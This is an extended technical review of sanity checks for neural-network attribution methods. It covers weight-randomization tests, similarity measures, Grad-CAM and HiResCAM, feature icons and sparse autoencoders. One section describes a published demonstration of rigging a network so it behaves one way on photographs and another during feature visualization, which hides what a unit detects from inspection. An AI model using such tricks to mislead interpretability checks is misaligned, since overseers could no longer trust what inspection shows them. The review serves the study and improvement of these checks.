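They say the remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from multiplying by the image. When they multiplied digits by random numbers, the products had an average correlation of 0.424. The trained and randomized maps therefore agree only about as much as two random maps of the same digit would. This supports their claim that integrated gradients respond to the weights. But it also means that when a user ranks pixels by the size of their attribution, part of the ranking comes from the image.

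Sundararajan and Taly make a similar point in their note about how maps are displayed. When they showed positive and negative attributions separately, parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as the network became random. Rescaling every map to the same brightness range also hides the size of the attributions. The sum of the integrated gradients approached zero as the randomization progressed, and a display with a fixed scale would have shown the map fading.

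In their main paper, Adebayo and colleagues accepted the point about signs but still rescaled every map, and argued in a footnote that properties such as completeness do not affect how people perceive the maps. For networks trained on shuffled labels, they thought an analyst could still mistake the maps for legitimate ones.

Neither side tested this on viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that more work was needed on how people interpret the maps. The later user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* gives the concern some support, since participants rarely rejected a faulty model because of its maps. Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the workshop paper had failed to show that attribution methods are untrustworthy.

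### The choice of similarity measure

A more general problem is that noise scores well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for SSIM. One factor in SSIM depends on the covariance of the two maps, which measures how far their values rise and fall together. If the covariance is zero, SSIM is at most

c₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)

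where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps. For maps with values between 0 and 1, the constant c₂ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.04, the limit is about 0.01. Random maps would therefore show almost no similarity, which counts as an excellent result on the weight test.

A low score can mean that a method responds strongly to the weights or that its maps were noisy from the start, and the test cannot separate the two. This matters for plain gradients, because gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. Binder and colleagues show that rank correlation and the average squared difference between maps have the same weakness. Two unrelated maps with averages near zero, each scaled to an average squared value of 1, have an average squared difference of about 2. In their experiments, plain gradients and integrated gradients came close to that value.

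A useful control would compare the maps of two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. If these maps differed as much as those of a trained and a randomized network, the low similarity in the randomization test would be weak evidence that the maps changed because the network lost what it had learned.

*Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes an attribution method based on game theory, takes this criticism into account only in part. It runs the cascade on 565 images and leaves out SSIM because of the objections by Binder and colleagues, but it keeps the unsigned rank correlation, to which their proof also applies.

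The measures can also give conflicting results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a method called SplitLRP on VGG-16 after randomizing the last three layers. The maps from before and after randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and an oriented-gradient similarity of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. SSIM suggests a considerable change, while the other two measures show almost none.

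*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a disagreement in the opposite direction for an image classifier that produces its own explanation map. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. This is because two unrelated maps with the same average have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 if their values typically vary by 20% around it.

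Scaling can also distort the comparison. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, which may depend on a single extreme pixel. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the square root of the average squared value, which uses every pixel. The choice of divisor affects SSIM but not rank correlation, because dividing a map by a positive number does not change the ranking of its pixels.

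Finally, some of the change in a map may be numerical error. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the error with which a map predicts changes in the output, for integrated gradients on an Inception network. It rose from 2.8 in the trained network to about 1,200 once the cascade had reached the highest group of convolutional blocks, and to 12.7 million one group later. They suggest that random weights make the network less smooth, so the path integral needs more steps for an accurate result. But infidelity also grows with the size of the network's outputs, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from inaccurate integration.

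### Features that survive in the lower layers

Randomization destroys only part of what the network learned until the cascade reaches the bottom layer. Adebayo and colleagues had already conjectured in their workshop paper that low-level features dominate the explanations. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure as long as those features survive.

Divide the network into a lower part φ, which keeps its trained weights, and an upper part g, which becomes random:

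f(x) = g(φ(x))

If φ does not respond to a patch of lake, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever g is. A faithful method must therefore give the patch zero attribution both before and after randomization. The two maps will match there, and a method could make them differ only by falsely attributing the output to the patch.

Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomized the rest five times. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute maps for photographs of a tench, a golf ball and a church. The outlines of the fish and the golf ball stood out before and after randomization, while the grass and the surface of the lake stayed mostly blank. Maps that explained the activations at layer 12, without using the upper layers, showed a similar pattern.

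Strong activations also tend to keep a strong influence. Suppose that a random unit receives input from two equally large groups of channels, and that every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. The unit's weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues puts the probability that the weak group contributes more at

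½ − arctan(10)/π ≈ 3.2%

or less. Even with nine times as many weak channels as strong ones, the limit is only 9.3%. Binder and colleagues estimated such probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them to be low.

The theorem covers only the size of the contributions. Random weights are just as likely to make the strong group's contribution negative as positive, so its sign becomes random. This fits the 2018 results for gradient times input and integrated gradients, which preserved the outline of the bird but not the signs. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading when it uses absolute values.

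In some networks, randomizing a layer barely changes the output. A residual network, or ResNet, has skip connections that carry activations past a layer and add them to that layer's result. If the skip connection contributes 5 to a score and the layer contributes 1, random weights might change the 1 to −1. The score would fall from 6 to 4, but it would still come mostly from the skip connection. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, and the maps changed little.

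A similar effect may explain a result in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), whose method explains why a network places two images close together or far apart. When the researchers shuffled the weights of the fourth layer alone, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.92. When they shuffled every layer from the top down through that one, the correlation was 0.02. Testing layers one at a time can make a method look insensitive when the network has hardly changed.

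However, the skip-connection argument barely applies to the original cascade. Inception v3 has no such connections, and the cascade starts by randomizing the layer that computes the logits, which makes every class score random. The rest of the objection explains why two maps should share some structure, but not why they should be almost identical. Sixt and colleagues found that several methods gave nearly the same map for different classes in the same trained network. That comparison involved no randomization, so features that survive randomization can't explain the similarity.

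### Conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began their study because the weight test gave different results from another common test, the occlusion test. In an occlusion test, researchers cover the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measure how far the network's score falls. Binder and colleagues ran this test on three networks, blurring the 30 highest-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On the weight test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three.

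This result does not show that guided backpropagation explains why the network chose a class. Its maps resemble line drawings, and blurring removes the fine detail that a line drawing marks. Hiding the most detailed parts of a photograph might lower the score even if the map held no information about the class. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have tested this possibility. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that occlusion creates partly implausible images and that different ways of covering a region give different results. Several of them co-wrote the 2015 paper on layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that did well.

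They recommend using the weight test only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank methods that pass. This is close to the original purpose, since Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a first check. The published version of the critique also warns that researchers who tune a method's settings to do well on the test may choose noisier maps.

Binder and colleagues also suggest ignoring pixels that the intact layers don't respond to and leaving out the part of an explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that both changes are hard to define precisely or depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer apply in the same way to every network.

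### Images with only one thing to highlight

A map may also stay the same because the correct map is the same for a trained network and a random one. In an MNIST image, the digit is the only thing on a black background, so both networks could respond to it, and an accurate map would highlight it in both cases. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 NeurIPS workshop paper. They think the same problem may affect ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object that matches the label.

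They describe the problem in terms of cause and effect. The task determines which images the researcher tests and also what the trained network learns, so it can make a map look independent of the network when it is not. Their remedy is to compare the maps for several tasks *t* and average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map for image x, Mₜ is the network trained on task *t*, and M′ is the random network. P(t | x) is the probability of task *t* given image x. The 2018 test corresponds to using only ordinary tasks such as naming the digit.

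Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

| Images | What the network has to identify | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Digits, about half of them cut off at the middle** | Whether the digit is whole | Perfect |
| **Digits, some with a rectangle or circle added** | The added shape, or the digit | 99% |
| **Two photographs side by side** | The object from one group of classes | About 77% |

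For the second task, they trained one network to recognize the shape and another to recognize the digit. On the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. For the pairs, they put an object from a relevant group, such as an espresso, beside one from an irrelevant group, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation gave positive values to both photographs for a random network and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet. For a network trained on the pairs, it highlighted only the espresso. Plain gradients also passed these tests.

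The experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on the learned weights, but they consist of example pictures without similarity scores. They also compare complete networks without randomizing the upper layers separately, so the result is compatible with the corrected account of guided backpropagation, in which the map depends on the lower layers but hardly on the upper ones. Baboons never affected the correct label in the pairs task, so training could have suppressed their features early in the network. The cat and dog photograph that Sixt and colleagues used was a harder test because the network had to recognize both animals.

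A defender of the 2018 test could also reply that a map can be accurate and still unhelpful. If the map highlights the digit in both a trained and a random network, it can't help a user find out whether the network has learned to read digits. That would be a reason to reject the method for that use on that dataset, but not to reject it everywhere.

Yona and Greenfeld accept the premise that a method independent of the model is useless for debugging. They worry that a careful version of the test may be too weak, because a method can pass by responding to the weights on just one task. They would rather compare methods for a specific use, with images designed for the purpose.

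Kokhlikyan and colleagues found with BERT that the kind of data can also affect the result. On MNIST with shuffled labels, their integrated gradients maps still showed the digit when the method included multiplication by the input, but looked random without it. They recommend computing both versions to see how much of the map comes from the input.

### Smooth and efficient versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two changes to the weight test in response to the critique led by Binder. They first presented these changes in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin worked on both the critique and the 2024 paper.

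The smooth version is meant to stop noise from giving a method an advantage. It adds random noise to the image N times, averages the N maps for the trained network, does the same for the randomized network, and compares the averages. Hedström and colleagues recommend N = 50 because larger values changed the results little. They also randomize from the bottom layer upwards, so that trained low-level features don't survive the first step.

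As expected, smoothing made the gradient-based methods look less sensitive to the weights, while methods such as guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell by only roughly a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the gap, or averaging 50 maps does not remove enough noise.

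Smoothing also changes the method being tested, so a smoothed test of plain gradients in effect evaluates SmoothGrad. Starting at the bottom has a disadvantage too, because randomizing the first layer disrupts everything above it. Even a method that ignores the upper layers may then appear to respond well. The original order is better at revealing this failure, which guided backpropagation has.

The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

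ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin *i*. Entropy is low if most pixels fall into one bin and high if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy after every weight has been randomized:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Suppose a trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of three others, while the random network's map has 25% in each bin. The entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, and the score is 0.47. A method that returns unrelated noise for both networks scores about zero, because the two histograms are similar. The efficient version therefore doesn't give noise a high score, and it requires only one randomized network.

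However, a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If the highlighted area moved from the bird to a branch and the values stayed the same, the score would be zero, although the explanation had changed completely. For plain gradients of a linear model, the score is also zero if the trained and random weights happen to follow the same distribution, even though every entry in the map is different. The score relies on the assumption that a faithful map becomes more complex when the network is randomized, which is a stronger requirement than that the map should change.

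Recent work still uses the weight test despite these objections. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of whether an explanation reflects the model. The review includes versions that randomize the whole network, single layers, or successive layers in either order. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the critique by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only alongside other evidence.

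### Methods that pass and still mislead

A method can pass the tests and still give false explanations. For example, a method could compute plain gradients and reverse every sign. Its maps would differ between trained and random networks exactly as much as plain gradient maps do, so it would get the same score on any measure that treats the two signs alike. But each pixel that raises the class score would appear to lower it. Shifting every map ten pixels to the left would also barely change the comparison, but the maps would highlight the wrong places.

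*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) teaches them as a minimum that even the simplest method should meet. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies this distinction to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model. Its researchers randomized the model in stages from output to input, and every method's maps had collapsed by the final stage. They took this as evidence that the maps depended on the learned weights, but not as evidence that the maps were scientifically valid.

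The gradient can also change without any change in the network's predictions. Suppose that a bird classifier has two classes, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three pixels. The second row of the table shows the result of adding 5x₃ − 2x₁ to both logits:

| | Junco logit | Finch logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original network** | 2x₁ | x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ |
| **Altered network** | 5x₃ | x₂ − 2x₁ + 5x₃ | 2x₁ − x₂ |

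The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so both networks give every image the same probabilities. But the gradient of the junco logit highlights the first pixel in one network and the third in the other, even though the third pixel doesn't affect the prediction in either. Plain gradients would still pass the weight test, because new weights would change the gradient in both networks. In 2021, Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that logit gradients can be altered without changing the predicted probabilities. The problem arises when a user wants to explain the choice between classes but the method explains only one logit. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is the same in both networks.

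Completeness doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises f and lowers g, since their derivatives are 1 and −2. A user who takes the positive attribution to mean that increasing x would raise the output would therefore be wrong about g.

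The same thing can happen in networks with many inputs. Suppose the output gains an extra term that depends on one input and has the same value at the baseline and at the actual point. A method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom gives this term a total attribution of zero, so the map doesn't change. But the term can have any slope at the actual point, so the user can't learn from the map how the output responds to a small change in that input. This argument assumes that the network could be either the original or the modified function, and that the user wants to know about such changes, not just to divide up the difference from the baseline. Bilodeau and co-authors published broader impossibility results for feature attribution in 2024.

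Removing the highlighted pixels gives more direct evidence than randomizing the weights, but accuracy may fall only because the network has never seen images with missing patches. In 2019, Hooker and co-authors proposed a benchmark that retrains the network after removing the pixels. Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it also produces a different network. Suppose the original network recognizes juncos by their beaks, although the wings would have been enough. A correct map highlights the beak. After the researchers remove the beaks and retrain, the new network can use the wings and be just as accurate, so the correct map appears to have highlighted something unimportant.

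## What the tests imply for attribution to hidden layers

Most of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested assign credit to pixels. Grad-CAM, which passed both tests, computes its map from a hidden layer, as the Distill interfaces do, and its formula resembles that of spatial attribution. Its result is therefore the most relevant of the 2018 results to the interfaces. But it covers only the last convolutional layer, while the interfaces also use earlier layers such as mixed4d.

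### Spatial attribution and Grad-CAM

Let a(x, y, k) be the activation of channel *k* at one position, g(x, y, k) the gradient of a class's logit there, and ḡ(k) the average of that gradient over all positions. The two methods then compute:

| Method | Score at position (x, y) |
|---|---|
| **Spatial attribution** | Σₖ a(x, y, k) × g(x, y, k) |
| **Grad-CAM** | ReLU(Σₖ a(x, y, k) × ḡ(k)) |

Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes evidence against the class. Leaving that step aside, the scores differ by

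Σₖ a(x, y, k) × (g(x, y, k) − ḡ(k))

In GoogLeNet, as in Inception v3, the two methods do not differ at the last convolutional layer, because each channel has the same gradient at every position. At mixed4d the gradient varies by position, so the methods can differ.

Suppose a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 on the left of a photograph and 2 on the right, with gradients of 1 and −0.5. Spatial attribution multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 4 and −1. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.25, which gives 1 and 0.5. The ear on the right therefore appears to support the class, although it lowered the score.

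Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, recommend dropping the average for this reason. Their replacement, HiResCAM, uses the same formula as the Distill article's spatial attribution, but without the article's changes to the gradient. They prove that HiResCAM shows each position's exact contribution to the logit when it is applied to the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows.

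Draelos and Carin also measured how far each method's maps were from the network's own calculation, using photographs of 20 kinds of object and two networks that, unlike GoogLeNet, do not average each channel before the final layer. The average distance for each kind of object was between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM and always zero for HiResCAM. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, because the paper takes the products of activation and weight as the correct answer, so the figures measure Grad-CAM's error but do not independently test HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for earlier layers, such as mixed4d.

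Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, devised a test that can show an attribution is false. They arranged four photographs in a square, passed each one through the network separately, and gave each its own output, so only one photograph could affect a given score. The photographs at the top left and bottom right showed the same class. When they explained the score for the top left, Grad-CAM also highlighted the bottom right, which could not have influenced it. Activation times gradient gave the bottom right no credit, because the gradient there was zero.

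In a second experiment, the network processed the whole square at once, with each of the four photographs showing a different class. Rao and colleagues measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of the class in question. Activation times gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer but poorly at a middle layer, which they blame on noisy gradients. In VGG11, one of their two networks, three convolutional layers follow that middle layer. The longest route from mixed4d to the logits has six, so the good result at the last layer may overstate how well the method works at mixed4d. However, a poor score does not prove that an attribution is false, because a network can use features from the wrong photograph, for instance if two of the four show dogs.

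Blurring the finished attribution maps improved them considerably in VGG11 but not in ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization explained the difference, because it centres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. A version of VGG11 with batch normalization did behave like ResNet18. GoogLeNet has no batch normalization, so the ordinary VGG11 is the better guide to it. The VGG11 result gives some support to the smoothing in the Distill article, but only indirectly, because the article smooths the gradient before multiplying it by the activations.

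### Activations in place of pixels

Grad-CAM passed the weight test even though its result on SSIM, one of the four similarity measures, suggested that it had failed. Adebayo and colleagues found that its SSIM scores were among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. The coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps may explain this. Inception v3's last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, so each cell is about 37 pixels across in the enlarged map, while SSIM compares windows five pixels wide. The map hardly varies within such a window, so the constants in the SSIM formula push the part of the score that compares patterns towards 1.

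Only the first of the 17 stages in the cascade resembles a test of a hidden-layer interface. From the second stage on, the randomization also changes the activations that Grad-CAM uses, so a different map no longer shows that the method responds to the layers above.

The results for gradient times input are less encouraging for the interfaces, because activation times gradient has the same form. Draelos and Carin argue that HiResCAM avoids the problem because it does not multiply by the raw image. They support this with the formula, not a randomization experiment. They are right about the image, but HiResCAM multiplies by the activations, which can affect the map in the same way.

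A notation used by Rao and colleagues makes this clear. They write a network as an upper part applied to the output of a lower part:

f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

If f_pre ends at mixed4d, then f_explain is a smaller network whose input is a block of 103,488 activations. Activation times gradient at mixed4d is gradient times input for that smaller network. Randomizing its weights leaves its input unchanged, so the sizes of the attributions should partly survive and their signs should become random, as they did for pixels.

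A rough calculation shows which positions and channels would keep their large scores. Suppose that random upper layers produce independent gradients with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The attribution to a position then also averages zero, and its standard deviation is

σ × √(Σₖ a(x, y, k)²)

The square root is the length of the activation vector at that position. The activation grid in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* draws each cell with an area proportional to this length. An unsigned attribution map from a random network would therefore tend to highlight the cells that the grid already draws large.

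The same holds for channels, with the sum running over positions. The effect grows as the channels' activity becomes more unequal. If the activity typically varies by a factor of three around its average, the logarithms of the unsigned attributions from two unrelated random networks have a correlation of about 0.5. For a factor of ten, the correlation is about 0.8. Channels that do not fire increase the agreement further, as black pixels do in an image. Real gradients are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide.

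For a photograph of a dog, the most active channels are likely to include detectors of ears, snouts and fur. If the upper layers were random, about half of these channels would still get positive scores for "Labrador retriever", so the top of the list would contain parts of dogs and look like a sensible explanation. The same parts might also appear as evidence for "banjo". The icons could therefore mislead a viewer the way the outline of the junco did in the 2018 tests.

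### Signed scores for two classes

The dog and cat example in Lucid's notebook is some evidence that activation times gradient responds to the layers above mixed4d. The notebook uses the same six groups and the same activations for both classes, so any difference between the two rows of scores must come from the gradient. If the activations determined most of the ranking, the rows would look alike.

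The six groups' rankings for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" are clearly not nearly identical. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.26 with signs and −0.71 without, though six groups are too few to conclude that the rankings are truly opposed. In the experiments of Sixt and colleagues, the methods that failed this kind of comparison gave almost the same map for every class. The comparison here uses only one photograph, and switching classes changes only the weights of the logits layer, not those of the layers between it and mixed4d.

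The example also shows why the signs of the scores matter. For "tiger cat", group 3 has the largest score by absolute value, at −1.98. A heatmap of absolute values would show it as the most important part for recognizing the cat, although it was the strongest evidence against the cat. Grad-CAM's ReLU would instead hide any position where the negative evidence outweighed the positive.

The notebook prints these attribution scores as numbers but leaves them out of its graphical display, which shows the photograph and, for each group, a map and an icon. The maps come from the activations, and the icons come from feature visualization at mixed4d, which uses no weights above that layer. Replacing every weight above mixed4d with a random number would therefore leave the display unchanged, apart from small variations in how the software draws the icons. The second example, which uses a photograph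 of flowers, computes no attributions.

The groups describe what the network detected, so this is not a flaw in them. But a viewer who takes the pictures as an explanation of the classification is relying on something the upper layers cannot affect. The article's method for making groups compatible across layers does use attribution to form the groups, so random weights in higher layers could change those pictures too.

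### A weight test for hidden layers

A suitable weight test for the interfaces would keep the detectors and randomize only what the network does with them. For mixed4d, it could work as follows:

1. Run a set of photographs through the trained network up to mixed4d and store the activations.
2. Compute the signed attributions of every position, channel and group to several classes.
3. Replace the weights above mixed4d with random ones, starting with the logits layer and working down through mixed5b, mixed5a and mixed4e.
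4. At each stage, run the stored activations through the upper layers again and recompute the attributions.
5. Compare the old and new attributions, and repeat with many sets of random weights.

The comparison should use signed rankings of the channels, because unsigned rankings can agree for the reasons given above. It should also include the differences between classes. In the dog and cat photograph, four of the six groups clearly favour one animal over the other. If a random network gave each group either sign with equal probability, independently of the others, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of reproducing those four signs. A comparison using one photograph and one random network would therefore prove little.

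Ranking the channels by activation alone would be a useful baseline. If the attributions in the trained network ranked them in almost the same order, the gradient would add little to the display.

Another control would be to keep the layers up to mixed4d fixed, give the upper layers new random weights, and train only the upper layers on the original task. Each mixed4d channel would still detect the same thing, so the new attributions could be compared directly with the original ones. Retraining the whole network would not allow this comparison, since channel 200 might then detect something else. If the retrained network's attributions matched the original's much more closely than the random networks' did, the attributions would reflect something the upper layers consistently learn in training.

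The experiments described so far do not include this test. Adebayo and colleagues come closest with the first stage of their cascade for Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues compared methods across layers, but only in trained networks.

The article's altered gradient for max pooling needs a separate test. Above mixed4d, it affects only one strided pooling layer. It divides the gradient into shares that are never negative, so it cannot reverse a sign, and the convolutions on either side keep their negative weights. The rule is therefore unlikely to cause the collapse that affects many forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. But this is a prediction, and the shares add another factor that depends on activations rather than the weights higher up. Running the test with both the true and altered gradients would show whether the change makes spatial maps less sensitive to the upper layers.

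Even a clear pass would leave the accuracy of the attributions to be checked by intervention.

### The reliability of the icons

An interface with correct numbers can also mislead if its icons are wrong. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). Been Kim, one of the paper's senior authors, also worked on the 2018 tests.

They built a small circuit around a unit that detects feathers, F, and one that detects donuts, D. A third unit, E, outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

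B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

For a photograph, E = 1, so the constant forces B to zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its icon shows a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the icons of the entire last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%.

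Activation times gradient would not reveal the deception. For a photograph of a bird, the attribution to unit A would correctly reflect the feather detector's effect, but the interface would show a picture of a donut next to it.

A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units with a negative bias large enough to keep them inactive on photographs. Feature visualization usually produces much stronger activations than photographs do, so the units became active only during visualization. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made all 512 icons nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

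Both demonstrations require someone to tamper with the network. To look for a similar problem in an ordinary GoogLeNet, the researchers checked at each layer whether the feature visualization of a class, such as "cat", activated the same units as photographs of that class. On their similarity scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

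Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion for the Distill icons, because the experiment used visualizations of output classes, where the researchers knew what each unit should detect, while the icons represent hidden channels. A picture can also convey what a unit detects even if its texture and colour differ from those of photographs. The result is still a good reason to show each icon next to photographs that activate its channel, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend. They also recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it.

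The paper adds a mathematical argument about how little the most exciting image says about a unit. Consider two units that respond to a single input x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(10x − 9) and h(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 10x)

Both units have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and reach 1 at x = 1, so feature visualization could return the same picture for each. But at x = 0.5, the first unit, which responds only to near-perfect examples, outputs 0, while the second, which responds to almost anything, outputs 1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing where a unit's minimum and maximum lie does not guarantee better predictions of its other outputs than guessing halfway between the two.

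A semantic dictionary avoids part of this problem because it shows the channel's actual activation for the photograph, so the viewer doesn't have to predict it. The meaning of that activation is still uncertain. A medium-height bar next to a floppy-ear icon could mean that the network detected an ear, or only something slightly like one.

The icons have one advantage over the saliency maps that failed the 2018 tests. Guided backpropagation can partly redraw the photograph, whereas feature visualization creates the icons from noise and never receives the photograph. If an icon looks like a floppy ear, the shape must have come from the network's weights, because the constraints on the optimization contain no information about ears.

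Other kinds of visualization provide less assurance. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reproduced the textures of photographs with an untrained version of VGG. It pointed out that if an untrained network can produce the same visualization, the result reflects the architecture and not the training. However, the method in that experiment was given a photograph to match.

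### Features found in random networks

The Distill article used matrix factorization to find groups of units that seemed more meaningful than single channels. Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder for a similar purpose. This is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and zⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time.

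Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a version of the weight test to these features. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from copies with random weights. Another language model then wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it. The researchers scored each description by how well that model could use it to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones.

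In many settings, random models scored similarly to trained ones. A control that gave each word a new random code every time it occurred scored close to chance, so the measure did not give high scores to everything. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models than in large ones.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features represented. In random models, a feature tended to respond to one or a few words or word fragments. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract concepts. The descriptions for random models may therefore have been accurate, since a feature that always responds to the same word is easy to describe. High scores show that a feature has a describable pattern, but not that the model learned that pattern.

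The result may not apply to every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are already sparse, since most words rarely occur, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the patterns that activate each feature stayed random. A third, "soft-frozen" version allowed the directions to move, but only within a limited angle of where they started. The researchers trained these versions on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with ordinary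 autoencoders:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruction of activations** | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| **Quality of descriptions** | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| **Detecting known concepts** | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| **Editing the model's answers** | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps show that these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But the soft-frozen features are less random than they sound, because they can still learn a great deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

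Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

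The Distill groups also come from a method that aims to reproduce the activations, so a good reconstruction would not show that the groups match the units the network uses. A small experiment could test whether the groups are as meaningful as they appear in the article. Factorizing the activations of a GoogLeNet with random weights would show how much structure comes from the photograph alone. Even a random network might separate a dog and a cat into different groups, because they differ in colour and texture, but the icons for those groups should not show anything like an ear.

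### What viewers conclude from attributions

Viewers can prefer a less accurate explanation because it fits their expectations. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers unlabeled pairs of maps for the same photograph and class, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM. The study used 250 pairs, and five workers answered each question. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

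Grad-CAM's maps differed more from the network's calculation for aeroplanes than for any other object. Yet the workers judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the aeroplane in 60% of answers and HiResCAM's in only 14%. The maps' average overlap with the aeroplanes' actual outlines was 36% for both methods. The workers' impressions of focus were therefore a poor guide to how the network had reached its answer, and an unreliable one to how well a map covered the object.

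Unlike the workers, the participants in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* had to decide whether the network was faulty. But they relied mainly on the labels and saw only maps over pixels, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better with attributions to positions, channels and groups. Icons might help a viewer notice that a network relies on the snow behind a dog, which a heatmap shows only as a bright area. They might also make a wrong attribution more convincing, because the icons listed for a dog photograph would include parts of dogs whether or not the attribution was right.

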